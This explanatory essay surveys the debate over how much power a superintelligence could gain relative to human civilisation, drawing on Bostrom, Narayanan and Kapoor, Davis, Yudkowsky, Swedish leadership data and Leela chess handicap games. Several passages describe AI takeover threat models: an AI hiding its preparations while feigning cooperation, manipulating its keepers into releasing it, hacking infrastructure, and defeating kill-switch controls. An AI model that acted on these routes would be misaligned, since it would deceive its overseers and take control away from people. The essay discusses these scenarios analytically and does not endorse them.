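# How powerful would a superintelligence be compared with human civilisation? Why AI researchers disagree

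## The question and the range of answers

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine, or group of machines, that thinks far better than people do. Many AI researchers think somebody may build one, and some think this could happen within ten years, but they disagree about what it could then do. Two researchers can both expect machines that beat every living person at mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning, yet one concludes that such machines could overpower humanity, while the other expects them to work for people as superb engineers. The two may agree about how well the machines would think but disagree about how much good thinking can achieve in a world of armies, factories, laws, storms and other clever agents.

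Public argument often mixes this question with whether and when such machines will come. In September 2026 CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%. It also quoted Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who said that today's systems come nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. They could both be right, since Mitchell was describing present machines and Hubinger future ones.

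### What the terms mean

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about this, claiming at the start of the paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

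Most writers now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the word as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would have any experiences, as the passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025) shows. He also did not require it to outperform humans in every domain. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the example of an imaginary machine that exceeds human performance in seventeen domains out of twenty. The paper contrasts this machine with a "savant", a system that far outperforms people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold.

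Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything people can manage now. A quality superintelligence has a better kind of thinking, roughly as humans do compared with other animals. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman equate speed with a processor's clock rate and the collective form with massive parallelism, but complain that nobody has properly defined quality. This matters because the boldest forecasts depend on quality, whereas engineers already know how to increase speed and numbers.

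All these definitions concern capability, which is how well a system performs cognitive tasks. Power is the ability to change the world in the direction one wants, even against resistance. A system sealed in a laboratory could be very capable but have hardly any power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this distinction. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they blame the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence for much confused reasoning about advanced AI, and propose discussing capability and power separately.

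People who fear an AI takeover can accept the distinction too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith attributes humanity's control over its environment to abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and cooperating. But he adds that people use these abilities within an inherited culture and technology, and that they hold the resulting power collectively. His examples include Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, which no one person, however clever, could have built.

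Three further terms describe how a machine might turn capability into power. An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round makes the next one faster or larger. Bostrom put the idea as a ratio, which Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, summarises: intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). In symbols, with *I* for intelligence, *O* for effort and *R* for difficulty:

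dI/dt = O / R

At first, human engineers supply nearly all of *O*. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so *O* rises as *I* rises. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, because the easy improvements come first, the two increases cancel and intelligence grows linearly. The formula therefore can't predict which kind of growth will occur until somebody measures how fast *R* rises.

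A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Whoever held a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, but a world government without rivals would also be a singleton, even if no machine were in charge. An intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage can each occur without the other. Several projects could go through an intelligence explosion at the same time, leaving none of them dominant, and a project with no competitors could slowly get far ahead without an explosion.

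### Stronger than whom?

Whether a machine counts as "superhuman" depends on which humans it is compared with. Good compared his machine with one man at a time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, describes it in its petition as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which could mean each human individually or all humans working together. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, chose the second reading when he spoke to CBS News in September 2026. He asked people to imagine an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us", and said it "would certainly count". This was a clear example, and a less capable system could presumably also qualify.

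These standards differ greatly. A machine might beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law and still discover less in a year than all the world's chemists working in parallel in their own laboratories. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, therefore sets the standard at an AI that outperforms collective human expertise, and likens dealing with one to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass "those of biological humanity as a whole", a comparison that leaves out humanity's machines.

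An economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows how much can depend on such wording. In the model, every person and every AI has a competence score for each productive domain and a separate score for coordination. An AI is "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every domain. It is "supercooperative" if the output per member of a firm staffed only by AIs grows without bound as the firm grows, which does not require it to coordinate better than the best humans. It is "superintelligent" only if it dominates the convex hull of human capabilities, which is the set of all weighted averages of human profiles. An AI could therefore be supercompetent but not superintelligent because it coordinates poorly. Even this strict test compares the AI with weighted averages of people, not with eight billion people working together.

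Barak and Edelman propose another comparison, between an AI with long-term plans and humans who have AI engineers and advisers of their own. They reason that people facing a hostile AI would use every tool they had, including other AI systems. Their example is two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with an AI staff. This seems the right comparison if capable AI is widely available and does what its users ask. Either condition could fail. The humans must also add something to what their AI could do alone, and a footnote in the essay gives a reason to doubt that they would. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine could consistently beat engines playing alone. Since the arrival of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess to a far higher standard, there seem to have been no major tournaments of that kind, presumably because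 the human would have nothing to add.

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to this part of his book, he counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This standard is demanding, particularly since the rest of civilisation would presumably also have very capable machines by the time such an AI existed.

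### Five positions

On the most restrained view, very capable AI is a tool that adds to human power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this view, compare AI to electricity and expect it to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. But they argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", partly because they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

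A second group accepts that AI agents could become very capable but expects each to be one strong actor among many. Barak and Edelman grant, for the sake of argument, that a system could be far superior to all of today's humans across many fields, but they still expect a world of conflict and competition in which all sides have advanced technology and no single system dominates. In a 2014 post that Brundage quotes, the economist Robin Hanson describes intelligence as a name for having many good mental modules. He thinks there is no one place to improve it, and so he sees no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of everyone else. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superintelligent capability could come as a wide range of services, each built for bounded tasks, without a single agent that has its own goals.

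Others agree that no single machine need be supreme, but worry that the machines together could be stronger than humanity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Even if AI systems were only about as capable as people, he wrote, whoever had the computing power to train the first such system could use it to run hundreds of millions of copies. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a world in which people hand their work to a great many AI systems, until they can no longer correct the course those systems set or survive if the systems all fail at once.

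Bostrom represents a fourth view, that a single machine could defeat humanity even if its abilities had definite limits. In the takeover story from his book, as *Superintelligence 8* retells it, an AI learns to improve itself, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when it expects to win. The AI does not need to be good at everything, because if it had strong research skills, it could use them to build the social skills it lacked. In a 2023 essay, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about AI for two decades, set the threshold for this danger at machines that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people do. He expected such machines to surpass people soon afterwards, and thought the likely result would be ruin.

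The most far-reaching view is that a superintelligence would rapidly master technology close to the limits of physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it would win by means people cannot foresee, just as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess engine without knowing which moves it will play. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is more specific. In its bad ending, quoted by the political scientist Henry Farrell in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, robots spread through the solar system, and by 2035 trillions of tons of planetary material have been turned into rings of satellites around the sun.

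Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland say much the same outside the story. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly with Narayanan and Kapoor, the three say they expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly as far as nanofactories (factories that build with molecular precision) and Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors orbiting a star). The joint text also shows that part of the disagreement between the camps is about timing rather than power. All five agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts, acts autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does so faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived in the next decade, things would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it so soon, because they think a system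 could reach that level only through slow contact with the real world. The median dates that Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave in 2025 were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The two camps are closer on what strong AGI could do if it were built tomorrow than the titles of their work suggest.

The five views are also not ordered from safest to most dangerous. Karnofsky, Bostrom and Yudkowsky would all say that AI could defeat humanity, and they disagree mainly about how much AI that would take. A tool can be as frightening as an agent if only a few people control it. Kokotajlo told his followers in September 2026, in a post that CBS News quotes, that even if the companies succeed in controlling superintelligence, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

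Farrell himself fits none of the five. *Understanding AI as a social technology* compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which are also vast, impersonal systems for processing information that people have lived with for centuries without fully controlling. On that view, something like Bostrom's collective superintelligence has long existed, and the interesting question is how AI will change the older systems.

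### The word "godlike"

The main arguments for a dangerous superintelligence do not depend on its having unlimited power, and some include numerical limits on that power. Descriptions of superintelligence as godlike or omnipotent often come from sceptics. Barak and Edelman conclude that there will be no "unitary nigh-omnipotent AI system", and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that enough intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". But some people worried about AI also use such language. Ian Hogarth, an investor who wanted AI companies to slow down, warned of "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in 2023.

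Bostrom, for example, estimated how much computation a civilisation could perform with all the matter and energy it might eventually reach in space. *Superintelligence 8* reports a figure of at least 10^85 operations, enough to run about 10^58 simulated human lives, which is enormous but finite. He also asked how capable an agent must be to claim much of that endowment if it is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents, and he concluded that humanity's present intelligence would be enough. Such an agent would not be omnipotent, since its success depends largely on having no opponents, which is why a decisive strategic advantage matters so much to Bostrom. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* likewise claims that human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit, because the brain is constrained by its cell count, energy supply and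 signal speed. An engineer could relax each of those constraints, though some limits would remain.

The word "omnipotence" matters because it makes the critics' task easier. A single thing that no mind could do, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead, is enough to refute omnipotence. To refute the claim that a machine could defeat humanity, critics have to show that it would fail at every workable way of doing so, and a machine that cannot predict next year's weather might still write a computer virus or design a pathogen. A reader made much the same complaint in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, arguing that the AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so the burden of proof falls on those who say that none exists. That puts too much of the burden on one side, since anyone who predicts a takeover must also describe a strategy that would work against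 alert and well-equipped opponents. The critics do have some excuse for using the word, because the difference between omnipotence and the ability to take planets apart might not matter to people living on one of those planets.

### Where the positions part

The two best-known camps disagree about which questions divide them. Alexander treats self-improving AI as a central issue, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is not central for them, because they do not think self-improvement would remove the obstacles outside the machine. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it safely without first giving it the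 right aims. Most of the dispute about power concerns five questions that a person can answer independently of one another.

1. How much additional power does each further increase in capability bring? These are the returns to intelligence. Bostrom's argument needs them to stay high well above the human level, and Davis doubts that they do.

2. How much headroom is there, meaning the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible? Yudkowsky and Soares need a great deal of it. Karnofsky needs almost none, since his machines win by numbers.

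3. How far ahead can any mind predict and steer events and people? Barak and Edelman rest most of their case on the answer "not very far".

4. Which steps can more thinking not speed up? Such a step is a bottleneck, and it sets the pace of the whole. An experiment that takes a month takes a month however clever the experimenter, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays of this general kind throughout the economy.

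5. Would capable systems stay roughly level with one another, and whose side would they take? Hanson expects innovation to remain spread out, so that no project escapes the rest. Karnofsky could grant him that and still fear the outcome, if the many machines had more in common with each other than with their owners.

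## Does more intelligence bring more power?

The argument that a superintelligence would be powerful is short. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, fitted it into one clause, warning that such a machine might become "unstoppably powerful because of its intellectual superiority" and the technologies it could develop. With the steps written out, it runs as follows:

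1. A superintelligence would be far better than people at cognitive tasks.
2. Those tasks include the ones by which people win power.
3. A superintelligence would therefore gain great power.

The first premise is true of any superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so the dispute is mostly about the other two lines. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that being much better at a task brings much better results. For example, a doctor who knows twice as much medicine will not cure twice as many patients if most of them would have recovered anyway.

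### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom offers six "cognitive superpowers" as evidence that gaining power is largely intellectual work. Intelligence amplification is skill at AI research, which a system could use to improve itself or build a better successor. Strategizing is the ability to plan for distant goals and reach them against clever opposition. Social manipulation is skill at reading and persuading people, which a machine might use to win supporters or talk its keepers into letting it out of a sealed computer. Hacking could let it steal money and computing time, or take control of infrastructure. Technology research might produce weapons or surveillance equipment that no rival has. Economic productivity is the ability to do intellectual work that people will pay for, and the earnings would buy hardware, services and influence.

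Each skill leads to power in the ordinary sense, and a machine could do much of the work by thinking and typing. If it could not persuade anybody to lend it computers, it might rent them with money it had earned, or hack into them.

Barak and Edelman doubt that the skills on this list would bring as much power. They say hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, and machines could replace them all without becoming the leaders of companies or countries. They think intelligence amplification may depend mainly on acquiring more hardware, if hardware drives progress in AI. They also doubt that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, arguing that no amount of it would get an unwilling dog to give up a bone. However, *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites an experiment in which GPT-4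 out-argued people more often than not. Barak and Edelman expect strategizing to bring little advantage because elaborate plans fail in a chaotic world.

Barak and Edelman's point about engineers is right for firms, where an engineer's output belongs to the employer, but it fits hacking badly. Engineers remain employees because of contracts, salaries and the law, whereas someone who can break into banks and power stations can become powerful without being promoted. A separate question is whether a machine could do this against defenders with their own AI tools, which Barak and Edelman think could make important systems much harder to attack.

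### Davis and Bensinger

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, as the formula dI/dt = O/R does. Davis argued that the forecast of a quick leap from human to superhuman level depends heavily on this simplification. He granted that processing speed and memory size are single quantities, but said that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence and that they do not seem to explain why one person is cleverer than another.

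Rob Bensinger replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2015. He pointed out that Bostrom offers the equations only as illustrations and says that a mind could instead be described by a profile of abilities. Bostrom is as critical of single scores as Davis is. Bostrom writes that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special tricks for passing IQ tests.

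Bensinger prefers a version of the intelligence explosion by the philosopher David Chalmers, which doesn't use the word "intelligence". Chalmers supposes that people can build systems that program better than people do, that those systems can build still better programmers, and that various reasoning abilities improve along with programming ability. This version avoids the complaint about equations, but a lot depends on whether runaway progress in programming would bring the other useful abilities along or leave them far behind. Bensinger lists this among five questions that he thinks matter most. A machine could be the best programmer in existence but a poor judge of how generals or voters will react. Bensinger noted that AI was already superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic but still subhuman at much else.

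Davis also denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had attributed humanity's power over nature to a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and he suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Bensinger answered that Bostrom never claimed such a strict correspondence. He added that the claim would be trivial if "intelligence" meant a certain kind of power. He thinks the word can reasonably be used that way, for power that does not depend on an agent's physical strength or particular surroundings.

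The remark in brackets matters because the argument changes with the definition. If intelligence means the ability to get what one wants, a superintelligence is powerful by definition. But then skill at mathematics and coding isn't enough to show that a machine is superintelligent, because the machine would also have to get its way when people resisted. If intelligence means skill at reasoning, mathematics and code are good evidence of it, but somebody must still show that the skill brings power. An argument that starts with skill at reasoning and switches to the ability to get one's way assumes this link without showing it. Bostrom avoids this mistake by naming six particular skills that people can check for separately.

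In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes how he conflated the two in a conversation. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had defined intelligence as power. If he instead defined it as skill with abstract concepts, he found that the most intelligent people, such as physicists, were not the most powerful.

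Bensinger answered Davis's charge of "virtual omnipotence" by arguing that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has clear limits. That is a fair answer to the charge of omnipotence, but Davis had also doubted the more modest claim that a machine could easily defeat "the united efforts of eight billion people". He thought people could keep the advantage by keeping physical control. Conventional, well-understood programs would run the power grid and the nuclear weapons, and each robot would contain a hidden device to cut its power or set off a small grenade. This plan works only if people prepare before trouble starts and notice it when it does. The relationship between greater intelligence and greater power was still one of Davis's disagreements with Bostrom in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019).

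Davis remarks that a faster machine merely saves time. In reply, Bensinger imagines sending a person a thousand years into the past with all the present-day knowledge and technology they want, and says this person could conceivably come to dominate that world. This seems right, but the traveller would dominate because of that knowledge and technology, not because of a better brain.

### Power from tools

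Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same example for their own side. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that people today differ little in biology from people of the distant past, and owe their far greater power to knowledge and tools. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, they see power rather than intelligence as the crucial variable in analysing risk. Barak and Edelman say that economic output has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution (so far as such comparisons mean anything), although people have much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

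Narayanan and Kapoor count AI as a human tool, so they compare a machine with people who have AI, and they doubt that the machine could be much more capable. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this comparison guarantees their conclusion, because it counts every improvement in the AI as an improvement in the human. The essay adds that AI systems can use tools too, so the history of tools does not favour people in particular.

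One way to test the tool view is to remove the user and see what changes. A pocket calculator does nothing without a user, but a chess engine plays just as well alone, since human partners no longer improve its moves. The more AI resembles the chess engine, the less sense it makes to credit people with its capability. Narayanan himself seems to expect AI of that kind in business. The forum post *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which he apparently predicted that chief executives would be able to hand over most or all of their big decisions to AI systems.

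Such a chief executive would add little to the firm's thinking but could still have the power to switch the system off, replace it or overrule it. Rich heirs are often in this position at the companies they own. They may understand nothing of the business, but the managers work for them because banks, courts and the managers themselves recognise their shares. The best argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that people can keep this kind of authority even after they stop contributing to the work. In a podcast that the Carnegie Endowment summarises, Kapoor argues that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have real power in the world.

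Radiology gives them some support. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan replies in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank, that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. He says this does not seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The example shows that hospitals do not automatically give a job to whoever reads scans best. But no AI is trying to take over from radiologists, so the example can't show what would happen if one did.

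Patel reaches a similar view of power with a different argument. He thinks people who imagine a scheming machine have picked up their intuitions from games such as Go and Diplomacy, whose designers made strategic reasoning decisive. In the real world, he argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Patel admits that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives, but he claims that training an AI to write excellent code does little to develop them.

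People can lose authority in two ways. A machine might take resources without permission, which is why hacking is so important on Bostrom's list. Or people might gradually give up control because the machine's decisions work out better than theirs, until nobody left in the firm can judge whether to overrule it. The chief executive who defers on every large decision has already given up some control, even if the legal power to refuse remains.

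### Are the people in charge the cleverest?

If intelligence were the main source of power, one would expect leaders to be exceptionally intelligent. Barak and Edelman test this with Swedish data from Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared the careers of Swedish men with their scores on the army's entrance examinations. Barak and Edelman give these averages:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
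|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 staff | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 staff | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large firm scored better than about 80% of Swedish men, and the average doctor better than about 88%. Yet the heads of large firms earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman say that if fast processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, around three standard deviations above the mean. No occupation could have met that test, because the army's scale stops at 9, only two standard deviations above the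 mean. Still, the heads of large firms averaged 6.7, well below 9, and it seems clear that boards do not simply pick the man with the best score.

The table also offers some evidence that intelligence brings power. All the leaders score above average, and among heads of firms the average score rises with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. One reader answered Patel by asking whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. The answer is clearly no, which suggests that intelligence matters a good deal even where it does not decide who wins.

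A leader's own score is a poor guide to how much intelligence the leader can draw on. *AI is not normal technology* points out that the most powerful people can't raise their own intelligence much, so they hire physicists. The head of a hospital company can likewise employ hundreds of doctors who would beat him on the army's test. Patel, citing the economist Garett Jones, makes a related point about countries: a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but national averages are strongly correlated with how nations fare. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking the world. The reader who asked about presidents was not reassured, because an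 AI can copy itself and share its memories, so even one AI is already something like a group.

A bigger problem with the Swedish data is that everyone in them is human. A small calculation shows why this matters. Let *I* be a person's intelligence and *L* everything else that brings power, such as ambition, charm, family and luck. Measure each from the average, in units of its standard deviation among people, and suppose that *I* and *L* are unrelated and that power *P* is

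P = 0.3 *I* + *L*

Intelligence then accounts for 0.3² / (0.3² + 1), or about 8%, of the variation in power among people, so anybody who studied presidents and company bosses would conclude that it hardly matters. But a mind 20 units above the average would get 6 units of power from intelligence alone. If *L* follows a bell curve, only a handful of the people alive get that much power from all other factors combined.

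This result holds only if the line stays straight. If intelligence brings no further power above 3 units, the same mind would get only 0.9 units of power from it, less than many people get from charm and luck. The Swedish figures fit both versions about equally well, because hardly anyone in Sweden is more than 3 units above the average. They can support the view that intelligence is one source of power among several, but they can't show whether Bostrom or Davis is right about minds far outside the human range. As Bostrom's remark about an IQ of 6,455 implies, nobody really knows what 20 units would mean.

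### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Some chess engines already play far better than any human, and people can test how far that skill makes up for fewer resources by removing some of the engine's pieces. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report from January 2025, its rating was above 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, was rated 2,833.

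These are Elo ratings, which turn a difference in strength into an expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

*E* is a player's average number of points per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, and the two *R*s are the players' ratings. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent expects about 0.91. Against an engine rated 3,600, Carlsen would expect about 0.012 points per game, or one point in 84 games. This figure is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines.

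The formula can also turn a score into a rating difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in November 2025, Leela played 31 games without one of its rooks against 17 club players and masters with an average rating of 2,166. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 22 points to 9. That score corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 × log₁₀(22/9), or about 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2,321. By this rough reckoning, playing without the rook lowered its performance by almost 1,300 rating points.

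Leela has also played stronger people. The scores below come from VnExpress, the bot team's own reports, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the handicap versions of Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) is the team's account of the games in which Leela gave up a queen for a knight.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time control | Leela's score |
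|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

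Skill evidently makes up for a lot of material. Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost heavily with an extra knight and clearly with an extra rook. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong titled players. Even after the organisers gave the humans an extra second per move, only Xiong came out ahead.

Leela gets these results by keeping the position complicated until its opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by a strong engine, and some people lost with 90–92%. But skill has limits, because no opponent, however good, could beat a player who had an extra rook and made no errors. And if Leela had only its king left, the rules of chess would not allow it to win.

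The humans' thinking time makes a big difference. Leela performed at 2,909 when it played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 in blitz games, mostly at three minutes plus two seconds a move. That was almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem, where people had far longer to think. For games at the slower speed, the team estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. If so, Carlsen would score about 92% of the points with the rook and 79% with the knight, by the Elo formula. Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2,473, well below Carlsen, won his first two games by steering for blocked, symmetrical pawn positions, a known weakness of engines.

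An engine that is better at ordinary chess is not necessarily better at winning from behind. Leela lost to Navara with its standard network and beat Liang with one trained for handicap games. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), the older handicap bots improved as they examined more positions per move, up to about 800 positions when playing without the queen and 10,000 without a rook. Beyond that they began to play like ordinary top engines and did worse, probably because a deep search assumes excellent replies, against which every move loses. A new search method added about 150 rating points against people online. To beat people from a losing position, the engine needed a way of playing that suited the mistakes people make, which it could not get by calculating further.

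Narayanan would say that chess overstates the advantage machines would have at other tasks. His slides distinguish tasks where people are limited by computation, such as chess, from tasks where they are limited by knowledge, such as medical research, and those where the limit lies in the task itself, such as writing. He thinks machines can get far ahead of people mainly in the first kind of task, and that most tasks are not of that kind. The handicap bots also had plenty of practice, with more than a million online games played by December 2025, whereas a machine that tried to take over the world would probably get only a few attempts before people reacted.

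In other ways, chess puts the machine at a disadvantage. Leela can't earn or steal extra pieces, win over its opponent's pieces, or hide that a game is going on. Outside chess, a machine that started with very few resources might be able to gain more, because all six of Bostrom's superpowers are ways to gain resources or use them better.

The organisers of the queen-for-knight challenge did protect Leela in one important way, by refusing the prize to anyone they suspected of using an engine. A player with that much extra material and a copy of Stockfish, an engine about as strong as Leela, would win practically every game. The scores therefore compare a machine with unaided people. Barak and Edelman have in mind opponents with AI of their own, who would need far less than a queen to win.

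## What the gap between humans and other animals shows

Statistics about people can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do, so writers who expect a superintelligence to be very powerful often turn to the larger gap between humans and other apes. Bostrom's book compares us to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

Bostrom developed the comparison in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, using Kanzi, an ape who had learned about 200 word symbols, and the physicist Edward Witten. He said that their brains are basically the same, although Witten's is a little larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring. He reasoned that the differences can't be very complicated, because complicated mechanisms evolve slowly and only about 250,000 generations separate us from our last common ancestor with Kanzi. Yet humans have built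 intercontinental missiles, while apes have got no further than broken-off branches. Chimpanzees have not benefited from being about twice as strong as a fit man of the same weight.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains differ from ape brains in fairly minor ways.
2. Those differences put the fate of the apes in human hands.
3. A machine's mind could surpass a human mind by at least as much.
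4. The fate of humanity could therefore come to depend on the machine.

Critics mostly doubt that better brains explain human dominance, or that the same thing could happen again. Few dispute that human brains are similar to those of other animals.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line extending far to the right, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end. People tend to picture the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, but Yudkowsky reasoned that the two have the same brain parts, with at most minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a noticeably different design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

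Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, but if Hofstadter was thinking of achievements, Einstein belongs far from the village idiot, because the village idiot has contributed no more to physics than the chimpanzee has. Both could be right, in which case a tiny change in design can make a huge difference to achievements. This would help Bostrom's case, but it would also mean that nobody could use the diagram to predict how much a machine further along the line could achieve. The line has no units because, as Davis complains, nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across animals.

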